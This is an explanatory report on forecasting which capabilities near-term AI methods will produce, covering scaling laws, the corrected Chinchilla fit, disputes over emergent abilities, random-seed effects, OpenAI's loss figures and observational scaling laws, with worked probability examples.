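# Forecasting which AI methods will produce which capabilities in the near term

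## What does it mean to forecast what an AI method will be able to do?

AI capability forecasting means predicting which tasks AI systems will be able to complete, and by when. A method is a way of building or running an AI system, such as training a larger model or letting a finished model compute for longer on each question. A capability is a kind of task that a system can complete at a stated rate of success under stated conditions. When developers choose a method, they know fairly well what it will cost but much less about which capabilities it will produce. Companies still have to prepare safeguards before a release, and governments write rules that often take a year or more to come into force, so both act on some forecast, even if nobody has written it down. This report covers near-term forecasts, which look one to three years ahead.

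A case from the spring of 2026 shows the difficulty. In March the US company Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had found security flaws in the Firefox web browser. When Anthropic tested whether the model could turn those flaws into working attacks, the model succeeded in two cases, after several hundred attempts and about $4,000 of computation. On 7 April Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that a newer Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, had produced 181 working attacks in a re-run of the test. They wrote that Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model for this and that the ability followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy.

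Anthropic partly predicted this change in its March post, which called it "unlikely" that the gap between finding flaws and exploiting them would "last very long". The prediction was right, but its timing was too vague for a security team to know whether to prepare for April or for 2028. The apparent size of the change also depends on the test. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview independently and found it ahead of earlier models but unable to attack well-defended networks reliably on its own, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*.

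### How developers build and run a model

Nearly all current general-purpose systems begin as a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In pre-training, developers feed the network an enormous body of text and code and adjust the weights so that it better predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

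Developers track pre-training by watching the loss. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next, and the loss is the average negative logarithm of these probabilities. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39, while a probability of one half would give about 0.69. A lower loss means the model predicts text better overall, but it does not directly show whether the model can repair a faulty program. Researchers test abilities like this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The score is usually the share of tasks the model completes.

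Post-training is all later training that shapes what the pre-trained model does. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on selected examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, and the training process rewards the good ones and penalises the bad ones. Human raters can judge the outputs. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses an automatic check instead, for instance comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or running a program against a set of tests. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, come mostly from this kind of training.

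Other methods do not change the model's weights. Inference compute is the computation that a trained model uses while it works, and an operator can increase it by letting the model write a longer chain of steps or make several attempts. Scaffolding is software around the model that gives it tools, such as a web browser or a memory, and lets it act in a sequence of steps. Both complicate forecasting because a model's capabilities can change after its training ends. Bengio and colleagues make this point about reasoning models, whose effective capabilities can rise after development as operators give them more computation.

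According to the same account, capability gains came largely from bigger training runs for most of the past decade. More recently, post-training and inference compute have supplied a growing share, although larger pre-training runs still help. This is an example of a method shift, a change in the method that supplies most of the new capability at the frontier. Method shifts give forecasters the most trouble.

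### Trend, mapping and invention

People who ask what AI will be able to do in two years may want any of three kinds of forecast. A trend forecast predicts how far some general measure will rise. A mapping forecast predicts which abilities a given method will produce, and an invention forecast predicts which methods people will have gotten to work by a given date. Evidence for one kind of forecast is often weak evidence for the others.

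The fullest defence of trend forecasting is *AI in 2030*, a report by the research institute Epoch AI, commissioned by Google DeepMind. It starts from the growth of computation in the largest training runs, which has been four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Five years of fourfold growth multiplies the total by 4^5, or 1,024, so Epoch AI expects the largest models of 2030 to use about a thousand times the computation of those at the time of writing. It then extrapolates progress on existing benchmarks, and states that this works only for benchmarks that already show progress. Epoch AI describes the result as a minimal baseline for what AI will probably be able to do.

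That condition excludes many tasks. Epoch AI gave "autonomously prove a new substantive mathematical theorem" as an example of a task on which scaling had so far brought little improvement. By the late summer of 2026, AI systems had recently resolved several open problems in mathematics, according to Adamczewski and Bloom in *FrontierMath Erdős*. The trend forecast was not wrong about this, because it made no prediction. But a reader who treated the baseline as the whole forecast would have missed one of the more striking abilities of the following year.

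Forecasting what an AI method will be able to do means predicting particular abilities, which a general measure can conceal. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) imagines six self-driving systems with the same average performance, 62.5%. One does worse as the road becomes more winding, another as the fog thickens, and in others the failures follow no simple pattern. A passenger who knows only the average cannot tell whether a particular journey will succeed. In the paper's framework, a prediction needs stated inputs and a measurable outcome. For a developer planning its next large model, the inputs would be the amount of training computation, the number of tokens and the size of the model, and the outcome would be accuracy on some task. Scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate such inputs to measures like loss, provide part of such a prediction, but performance on some tasks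 stays near zero in smaller models and then rises over a short range of scale.

Mythos Preview illustrates the difference between the two kinds of forecast. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a commentator's analysis of Anthropic's progress on the index, finds that the company made more than half a year of ordinary progress in about two months. A forecaster who extrapolated the index would have been off by several months, while one who tried to extrapolate the ability to write browser attacks would have had no trend to extend, because the success rate had been close to zero.

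Even after an ability has appeared, researchers can disagree about what produced it. In November 2026 Rikiya Takehi of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and his collaborators claimed that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra could work out what a small AI model was for by reading its weights, and could improve another by editing its weights. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* quotes an outside researcher, Fazl Barez of Oxford University, who thinks the ability probably arose only because the training material included earlier human experiments of the same kind. If Barez is right, particular data caused the ability, and a further increase in scale would not by itself produce others of this sort, so someone forecasting what the next model will be able to do needs to know whether he is.

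Invention forecasts that anyone can check are rarer. One example is Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024), a question on a public forecasting website about whether transformers will still lead on 1 January 2027. The transformer is the network design behind nearly all of today's language models. Nineteen forecasters gave it a 98% chance of still leading. That is a small group, and the answer also depends on how much a design can differ from the original and still count as a transformer. A bigger limitation is that the question doesn't cover changes in training. In the two years after it opened in May 2024, reasoning models became mainstream while the underlying design stayed the same. A forecaster could be right about the architecture without foreseeing that a change in post-training would soon make the best models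 more capable. Epoch AI concedes that such breakthroughs are "inherently hard to predict".

### Combining the forecasts

A government office usually wants a single number: how likely is it that AI systems will have this capability by that date? The forecasts combine through the law of total probability, which splits the future into the cases where a method works by the date and the cases where it does not:

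P(capability by date) = P(method works) × P(capability given the method) + P(method fails) × P(capability anyway)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new training method has a 40% chance of working within two years. If it works, it has a 50% chance of producing the capability in time. If it fails, there is still a 10% chance that existing methods or another new one will produce it in time. The forecast for the capability is then 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.20 + 0.06 = 0.26.

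In this sum, P(method works) is an invention forecast and P(capability given the method) is a mapping forecast. Trend forecasts mainly inform P(capability anyway), because they describe what happens if developers continue their current approaches. They also inform the mapping term somewhat, since a new method may work only when applied to strong models. For example, Epoch AI argues that reinforcement learning for reasoning worked only once models had become large enough.

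The table shows what happens to the forecast of 0.26 when one input moves by 0.1 and the others stay where they are.

| Input | Value in the example | Forecast if the input is 0.1 lower | Forecast if the input is 0.1 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(method works) | 0.4 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| P(capability given the method) | 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| P(capability anyway) | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.32 |

Changing P(capability anyway) moves the forecast more than changing any other term by the same amount. It is multiplied by 0.6, the probability that the method fails, while P(capability given the method) is multiplied by 0.4. P(capability anyway) has the larger weight whenever the method is more likely to fail than to work. People also tend to leave this term out. A forecaster who only multiplies 0.4 by 0.5 gets 0.20, which assumes that no other route to the capability exists.

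Changing every input by the same amount ignores the fact that forecasters are more unsure of some inputs than of others. A forecaster with almost no idea what the method would produce might put P(capability given the method) anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, which would move the forecast from 0.10 to 0.42. If the same forecaster were sure that P(capability anyway) lay between 0.05 and 0.15, that input would move the forecast only from 0.23 to 0.29. The input most worth studying is the one with the largest product of weight and range of uncertainty. For a new method, this will often be the mapping term, P(capability given the method).

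The weight of P(method works) is the difference between the two conditional probabilities, here 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. When that difference is small, the invention forecast has little effect on the capability forecast. If P(capability anyway) were 0.4 instead of 0.1, raising P(method works) from 0.1 to 0.9 would raise the capability forecast only from 0.41 to 0.49. A planner preparing for a capability that several methods could deliver therefore doesn't need to predict which of them will succeed.

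The mapping term also depends on when the method starts to work. Developers have time to scale up and apply a method that works in the first months of the period, but almost no time if it arrives in the last months. Suppose early and late arrival are equally likely, and the chance of the capability is 0.8 if the method arrives early and 0.2 if it arrives late. The average is then 0.5, as in the example. News that the method has been delayed by a year should therefore lower the forecast, even if everyone remains confident that it will eventually work.

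### What makes a forecast scorable

A forecast of what an AI method will be able to do is useful only if people can check afterwards whether the capability arrived. To be checkable, it has to specify a task, a success rate, a budget and a date.

A forecast's description of a task has to include the conditions. The attacks that Claude Opus 4.6 produced in March worked only in a test environment where Anthropic had removed some of a modern browser's protections. "AI can attack web browsers" was therefore true of that environment but not of browsers with all their protections, which most readers would assume it meant.

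The required success rate matters just as much. Bengio and colleagues report that the best systems of 2025 had a 50% success rate on software tasks that take a person just over two hours, but reached 80% only on tasks that take about 25 minutes. A forecast that "AI will do two-hour tasks" could therefore count as fulfilled or as far off, depending on the success rate the forecaster had in mind.

A larger budget can raise the chance of success because it pays for more attempts. A system that succeeds in 2% of independent attempts has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98^100) of succeeding at least once in a hundred. A 2% success rate may therefore be good enough where a computer can check the results cheaply. In Carlini and colleagues' search for flaws in an operating system, the run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50, but it was one of about a thousand runs that together cost just under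 $20,000. They point out that the $50 figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

Adamczewski and Bloom's mathematics benchmark fixes all of these conditions in advance. It consists of 68 problems that were open in August 2026, and an AI system must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Epoch AI allows each model one attempt per problem, with $300 and 72 hours of working time. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%. By 29 October, Epoch AI listed 17 of the problems as solved, counting solutions found with or without AI and on any budget. If two people had bet against each other on "progress on these problems by the end of October", each could have cited one of these results to claim they were right.

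Anthropic could have met this standard in its March remark by predicting that, by 1 July 2026, one of its models would produce at least 100 working attacks on the same test for no more than $4,000. A forecaster can assign a probability to that prediction, and rerunning the test can show whether it came true. A single result would still be little evidence of the forecaster's accuracy, since an event with a probability of 26% should happen about one time in four.

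The date also explains why the near term here means one to three years. Companies have already trained and are testing many of the systems that will determine what AI can do in less than a year, so a forecast over that period is largely a guess about release plans. Three years from the autumn of 2026 is 2029, and both Epoch AI and Bengio and colleagues judge that computation can feasibly keep growing until 2030. At four- to fivefold growth a year, the largest training runs in 2029 would use 64 to 125 times as much computation as today's. The period is also long enough for the main methods to change. Reasoning models went mainstream in the thirteen months between the first and second editions of the *International AI Safety Report*.

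## Why can a model's training loss be predicted when its particular abilities cannot?

Very large pre-training runs are expensive to repeat, so developers first train many small models, fit a formula to their losses, and extrapolate to the large one. These forecasts are usually accurate to within a few percent. Most particular abilities, such as writing a working attack on a web browser, have no such formula. One reason is that loss is an average over an enormous number of predictions, most of which are unrelated to any given ability. Chance and the way researchers score abilities also make them harder to predict.

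### The formula for the loss

The best-known scaling law comes from the AI company DeepMind. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters (another word for weights), on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted this formula to the final losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. For example, many names could follow "my sister's name is", and the right one cannot be predicted with certainty, however much the model is trained. A/N^a is the additional loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the additional loss from its limited training data. Researchers estimate the constants E, A, B, a and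 b from the small runs.

Hoffmann and colleagues used their results to design Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The following calculation uses the corrected constants from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024): E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658.

- Size term: 482.01 / (7 × 10^10)^0.3478 = 0.0815
- Data term: 2085.43 / (1.4 × 10^12)^0.3658 = 0.0752
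- Predicted loss: 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739

More than nine tenths of this loss is E, which no training can remove. Making the model ten times larger and training it on ten times as much text would take about a hundred times the computation and lower the predicted loss only to about 1.886. The part that training can remove would shrink by more than half, from 0.157 to 0.069.

Small differences in loss can matter a great deal. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, and the same formula gives it a loss of about 2.00. Chinchilla used the same compute budget and its predicted loss is only about 0.03 lower, but it outperformed Gopher on a large range of tests. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, was more than 7% higher, a gain that no one could have derived from the formula.

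The constants in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula were wrong, and the error went unnoticed for two years. Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI recovered 240 of the original data points by converting the colours of a published chart back into losses. The published formula fitted these points badly. Rounding was part of the problem. The paper gave b as 0.28 instead of the fitted 0.2849, which changes the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The fitting program had also stopped too early, because it averaged the errors instead of summing them. One of the original paper's lead authors confirmed this.

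Even without the rounding, the original constants give Chinchilla a loss of about 1.92, while the corrected ones give 1.97. For a model ten times larger, trained on ten times as much text, the gap grows from 0.05 to 0.08. Two formulas can therefore give similar predictions within the range of the experiments and increasingly different ones outside it. The original constants also implied that developers should use about 70 training tokens per parameter. The corrected ones imply about 20, the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues had used for Chinchilla based on their other methods.

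Researchers are still improving the formula, which adds the effects of model size and data as if they were independent. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found that this produces errors of several percent when a model is very large or very small for its training data. They raised the sum of the two terms to a power k, so that L = (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k + E. When they predicted three of their own larger runs from smaller ones, the change cut the average error from 5.17% to 0.70%. On a second collection of runs, the error fell only slightly, from 2.46% to 2.31%.

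These percentages make the forecasts look more accurate than they are, because E makes up most of the loss. An error of 2% in Chinchilla's predicted loss would be about 0.04, or a quarter of the loss that further training could still remove. Even so, developers who forecast loss have a formula, known inputs and a record of how large the errors tend to be, while forecasters of abilities rarely have any of these.

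### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

The most famous test of such forecasts is OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's final loss. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company extrapolated from models that used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The formula was simpler than Hoffmann and colleagues', with total compute as the only input and a constant for the loss that training cannot remove. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the run began, without using partial results. The prediction was very accurate for the loss on OpenAI's internal code, which the company had kept out of the training data.

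OpenAI also tried to predict a model's ability to write short Python functions. It used a set of programming problems called HumanEval and measured the pass rate, which is the share of attempts that work. The pass rate looks irregular as it climbs, but OpenAI found that the average of −log(pass rate) falls along a simple, smooth curve as compute grows, and researchers can extend that curve. For a single problem with a pass rate of 25%, −log(pass rate) is 1.39. Halving it to 0.69 means a pass rate of 50%, and halving it again means 71%.

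OpenAI used models with at most one thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how well GPT-4 would do on a set of problems, and registered the predictions before GPT-4 finished training. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The report shows the result only for the third easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. OpenAI says its predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

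For this prediction, OpenAI used only problems that every small model in the comparison could solve at least once in a large number of attempts, because the method takes the logarithm of the pass rate and the logarithm of zero is undefined. The method therefore covers abilities that small models already have in a weak form. It can't predict an ability that is new at the frontier, because if the small models never solve a problem, there is no curve to extend.

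GPT-4 also departed from an existing trend on a task called Hindsight Neglect, in which a model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking. Suppose a man pays $10 for a ticket with a 1% chance of winning $100, and he wins. The bet was still a bad one, since on average the ticket returns only $1. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the task is misleading because the model first reads worked examples in which every good bet won and every bad bet lost, and then has to judge a case where a good bet lost or a bad bet won. Larger models had been getting worse at this, so extrapolating from them would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 improved. OpenAI reported the reversal as an example of capabilities that "remain hard to predict".

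### The dispute over sudden jumps

Researchers were already arguing about how common such surprises were when OpenAI published that report. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli et al., 2022) and *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) described abilities that jump from near zero at a certain scale instead of following the smooth scaling laws. If abilities really behave this way, researchers may get no warning from measurements on small models.

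Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the models. For example, if a task has ten steps that each succeed or fail independently, and the model has to get every step right, its chance of completing the task is its success rate per step raised to the tenth power.

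| Success rate per step | Success rate on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

As a model's success rate per step improves steadily from 80% to 99%, a researcher who counts only completed tasks sees its score go from 11% to 90%. At a success rate of 50% per step, the model completes about one task in a thousand, so a small test of a hundred tasks will probably record a score of zero even though the model has already learned a good deal.

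However, people often care about whether a task is completed. A program that crashes at the ninth of ten steps is broken, and a browser attack that fails at that step does not gain access. Partial credit might show a researcher that an ability is developing, but the harm or benefit comes when the whole task is completed. The disagreement is therefore narrower than it appears, because the 2023 paper's explanation for many of the jumps does not make them any smaller for someone who uses the model.

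A forecaster could predict a particular ability by predicting the success rate per step and converting it to a success rate for the whole task. But the conversion magnifies errors. If the forecaster expects 0.95 per step on a ten-step task and the true rate is between 0.93 and 0.97, the success rate on the whole task could be anywhere from 0.48 to 0.74. The forecaster also needs to know how many steps the task has, which is easy for a sum and very hard for something like breaking into a computer network.

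Real steps are not independent either. Suppose a model succeeds at 80% of steps but can notice a failure and try once more, with the same chance of success. Its success rate per step rises to 0.96, and its rate on the ten-step task rises from 0.11 to 0.66. A model that gets better at checking its own work can therefore improve a lot on long tasks even if its first attempts at each step don't improve, and a forecast based only on first attempts would miss this.

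Some jumps also remain after the metric is changed. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports that, by the 2023 paper's own count, 8% of the datasets with the sharpest jumps in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, still showed them.

### How a multiple-choice score loses the trend

Scores on multiple-choice tests are also hard to predict, even though each question needs only a single answer and the arithmetic of the ten-step task doesn't apply. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced the calculation of a score from beginning to end to find where its link with compute breaks. They used five families of models and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks.

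The calculation begins with the log probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. This is close to what pre-training improves, and it usually rises steadily with compute. The researcher then converts it to an ordinary probability, which doesn't change how the models rank. This probability is still a share of everything the model might have written, including text that is not one of the options.

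The researcher then keeps only the probabilities of the available options and rescales them so that they add up to one. From here on, the result depends on the wrong answers as well as the right one. Finally, the researcher marks the question as correct if the right answer has the highest probability. If the right answer has 0.4, the model gets the point when three wrong answers have 0.2 each, but not when a single wrong answer has 0.6.

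An example with invented numbers shows how a model can improve and lose a point at the same time.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 0.020 | 0.040 |
| Probability of wrong answer B | 0.010 | 0.050 |
| Probability of wrong answer C | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Probability of wrong answer D | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Right answer's share of the four options | 50% | 40% |
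| Score on the question | 1 | 0 |

The larger model gives the right answer twice the probability that the smaller one does, so its loss on that answer falls from 3.91 to 3.22, as a scaling law could have predicted. But the probability of answer B, which is wrong, has risen even faster, so the score falls from one to zero. Changes like this are plausible because a model that has learned what kind of phrase belongs in an answer will tend to give more probability to all the options. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong answers usually rise together, but for any given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

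They measured how much each step of the calculation weakens the trend. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, they calculated how strongly the models' scores on each question correlated with their training compute. When the score was the logarithm of the right answer's probability, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. When they rescaled that probability to count only the available options, the share fell to 40%, and it fell further when they scored each answer as simply right or wrong. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

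This result complicates the 2023 reply, because it suggests that all-or-nothing scoring is not the whole problem. The group tried the Brier score, a continuous metric that gives partial credit by measuring how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer, but it did little to restore the trend. The Brier score also depends on the probabilities given to the wrong options, so the information was already lost by the time the researchers applied it.

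Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these accidents don't cancel out over hundreds of questions, because moving probability from one wrong answer to another changes the score only when one of them is close to overtaking the right answer. However, Samir Gadre and colleagues, whose work the same paper discusses, found clearer trends when they combined results from dozens of benchmarks. Combining benchmarks helps with trend forecasts but not with mapping forecasts.

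Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong answer separately, though they leave open whether this can work. The models they tested had at most 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Their explanation is also specific to tests with fixed options. A model writing a program or a proof has no such list to choose from and can go wrong in far more ways.

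### Identical models with different abilities

Experiments with repeated training runs have shown that the random seed adds uncertainty beyond that from scoring, and this would remain even with a perfect test. The seed is a number that determines a network's random starting weights and often the order of its training data. Two runs can therefore have the same design, size and data and differ only in their seeds. Large runs cost too much to repeat, so researchers usually plot a single run at each size.

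Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of small transformers to see what this practice hides. In one experiment, they trained 200 models of each size, using different random seeds, to add numbers with up to 35 digits, then tested them on numbers with 40. None of the smallest models could add the longer numbers. At many of the larger sizes, some models added them well, others failed, and few fell in between.

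As the models got larger, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success at a particular size. A researcher with one run at each size would most likely have seen the jump and reported an emergent ability. With different seeds, the same experiment could have produced a fairly straight line.

They found the same division in a real language model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Training it from scratch 80 times would have cost too much, so they reset its last layers to random values with 80 different seeds and trained it further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, the runs of the half-billion-parameter version split into two groups. Some scored close to zero because they had not learned to answer in the required format, and the rest scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. The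 1.5-billion-parameter version learned the format consistently.

The models still fell into two groups when Zhao and colleagues measured their loss on the MMLU answers instead of their accuracy, so the scoring rule did not cause the split. Their training losses, however, formed a single smooth cluster across the 80 seeds, so no one could have told from training loss alone which models had learned to answer the questions.

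In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (June 2026), Baherwani, Chen and colleagues at New York University studied when abilities appear during training. They used the Pythia models, a public collection with weights saved at many points in training. At each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, they had ten models trained from different random seeds. One task was to continue a repeated sequence by copying the item that had come next the first time. Some of the smaller models never learned it. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes, 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned it, but at different times. Larger models learned it earlier on average.

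Within a single run, the probability of the correct token stayed very small and then rose sharply between one saved version and the next. Because probability is continuous, this is further evidence that all-or-nothing scoring does not cause every jump. The researchers traced the change to attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine which earlier tokens the model uses in its next prediction. To continue the sequence, the model needed one head that attends to the previous token and another that finds the item to copy. When the researchers inserted the newly learned attention patterns into the version from just before the jump, it gained most of the ability immediately.

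Baherwani and colleagues favour an explanation by Eric Michaud and colleagues for how the loss can be smooth even if abilities arrive suddenly and at random. Michaud and colleagues proposed that a model learns a very large number of separate skills, each of them abruptly. If there were 1,000 equally important skills, each with an independent 50% chance of having been learned by a certain point, the model would have learned about 50% of them, with a standard deviation of only 1.6 percentage points. That share is easy to forecast, even though the chance that the model has learned any particular skill is still only 50%.

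Learning a single skill barely changes a model's average loss. Suppose a skill matters for one token in a million, and learning it raises the probability the model assigns to that token from 0.01 to 0.90. The loss on that token falls by ln 90, or about 4.5, but the average loss falls by only 0.0000045. That is far too small to notice, even if the skill is one a security team is worried about.

These experiments used small models and simple tasks, and Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend to larger models and more sophisticated abilities. In both studies, larger models acquired the abilities more reliably, so chance may matter little for abilities well within a frontier model's reach. It would matter most for abilities just coming into reach, the ones people want forecasts for. If the pattern holds at the frontier, even someone who knew everything about the next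 training run except the random seed could give only a probability that the model will acquire a given ability.

### OpenAI's loss figures since GPT-3.5

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), a post by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the losses of OpenAI's models from GPT-3.5 onwards. This makes it possible to compare loss and ability over several generations of models. Pachocki calls the loss log-perplexity. A loss is easier to picture as a probability. A model with a loss of 0.99 gives the correct next token a probability of e^−0.99, or about 37%, on average (strictly, this is the geometric mean).

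| Loss | Average probability of the correct token | Abilities that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive use of step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | More than 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking answers to open mathematical problems |

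The differences between the rows are small. The average probability of the next token is only ten percentage points higher for a system that answers open questions in mathematics than for a chatbot that converses fluently. Pachocki writes that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at these losses. He matched the abilities to the losses after seeing the models. Similarly, OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's loss in advance but only afterwards discovered much of what the model could do.

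Pachocki nevertheless considers loss the best single measure of progress, because he thinks surprising new abilities come mainly from improvements in pre-training and later training brings them out. He would like developers to agree on limits tied to it. OpenAI's own models fit this view poorly. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and only then began to fall again. He concludes that, if the figures are right, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, apart from GPT-4.5, a larger model.

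Letting a model reason step by step makes it far more capable but does not reduce its loss, which Pachocki lists among the metric's limitations. A forecaster in 2023 who knew GPT-5.2's loss in advance, and believed that loss determines ability, would therefore have expected a model much like GPT-4 and seriously underestimated GPT-5.2. The scaling law also does not account for anything developers do after pre-training, because its only inputs are the size of the model and the amount of pre-training text.

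The flat stretch may also be partly an artefact. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer fits 10% more text into each token, a model that predicts the text exactly as well as before will have a 10% higher loss per token, such as 1.00 instead of 0.91. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, the chart could understate progress. Mowshowitz raises this possibility and reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the chart's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it but cannot rule it out, partly because the test contains little text.

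The text is also all OpenAI's own code, so a developer could lower this loss by putting more code into the training data, without making the model better at other things. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), Raschka, who writes textbooks on language models, names the share of code in the training data as a possible source of further gains. Pachocki concedes that the code loss is a poor guide to GPT-2 and GPT-3, given the text OpenAI trained them on. Other companies use different data and test sets, so their losses are not comparable with OpenAI's. OpenAI plotted its losses against dates, not against training compute as Raschka would like, so outsiders cannot use the chart to fit a scaling law or to check whether the company's forecasts of loss are still as good as they were for GPT-4.

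Nobody knows E, the lowest possible loss, for OpenAI's code either, so it is unclear how much of the removable loss recent models have eliminated. If E were 0.50, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have removed 37% of the removable loss left after GPT-4. If E were 0.70, the same fall would have removed 71%. Pachocki expects that as models approach the lowest possible loss, smaller improvements in loss will correspond to larger gains in ability. Correcting the Chinchilla constants moved the estimate of E by 0.12 even with data from more than 200 runs, so a chart of a dozen or so models is unlikely to yield a precise figure.

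Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, where the average probability of the correct token is roughly one half. He writes, "I don't know what those capabilities will be", and adds that OpenAI may not be testing for them today. Because the forecast specifies a loss but no task, an observer could confirm that a model had reached that loss but would have trouble saying what result would prove the forecast wrong.

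## Can smaller or earlier models reveal an ability before it appears?

Smaller and earlier models can sometimes reveal an ability before it appears, if researchers already have a way to test for it. Since 2024, several groups have tried to forecast particular abilities by starting from a task instead of the loss. They measure something related to the task in weaker models and extrapolate to stronger ones. Their successful tests mostly involve modest increases in compute and models with similar training data, network design and settings.

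### Two procedures from 2024

Fitting a curve for a single task requires models at many scales, and few researchers can afford to train them. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, May 2024) proposed using models that other people had already trained. It used the scores of 77 models from 21 families, such as Meta's Llama-2, on eight standard benchmarks. All 77 were base models, which have had pre-training but no post-training.

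Compute is a poor basis for comparing model families because some developers get better performance from the same amount. The group therefore used principal component analysis, which finds a few weighted sums of the benchmark scores that capture most of the differences between models. Three sums captured about 97% of the variation. The first is close to an average of all eight benchmarks, the second emphasises mathematics and code, and the third mainly reflects programming. Within a family, the first sum rises almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute.

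To predict a new task, they fitted this formula to the weaker models:

score = σ(w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + w₃S₃ + c), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t)

S₁, S₂ and S₃ are a model's three sums, and the other letters are fitted constants. The function σ is S-shaped, so as the sums rise steadily, the score rises slowly at first, then steeply, then levels off. One task was unscrambling words, which earlier researchers had listed as an emergent ability. On this task, the fitted curve gives 9% at the level of Llama-2 7B, 44% at the level expected from ten times as much compute, and 85% at the level expected from a hundred times as much. A researcher with only a few models across that range could easily mistake the curve for a jump.

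For the main test, they fitted the curves on 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2 7B and predicted the scores of 30 trained with more. On four supposedly emergent tasks, two of which used a lower compute cutoff, the typical error was 6 to 11 percentage points, compared with 11 to 35 when training compute was the only input. They also preregistered their formulas and checked them four months later on 20 newer models, and the predictions were again good. On AgentBench, a set of tasks in which a model takes actions over many rounds, they predicted the scores of the strongest models, including GPT-4, from those of much weaker ones with an error of about 1.5 points.

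However, the prediction for GPT-4 used GPT-4's own scores on the standard benchmarks. The procedure therefore estimates how an existing model will do on a task it hasn't yet been tested on. Forecasting a model that doesn't exist yet also requires estimating the three sums from its planned compute, and that relation differs between model families. The curves also depended on weaker models that already scored slightly above chance.

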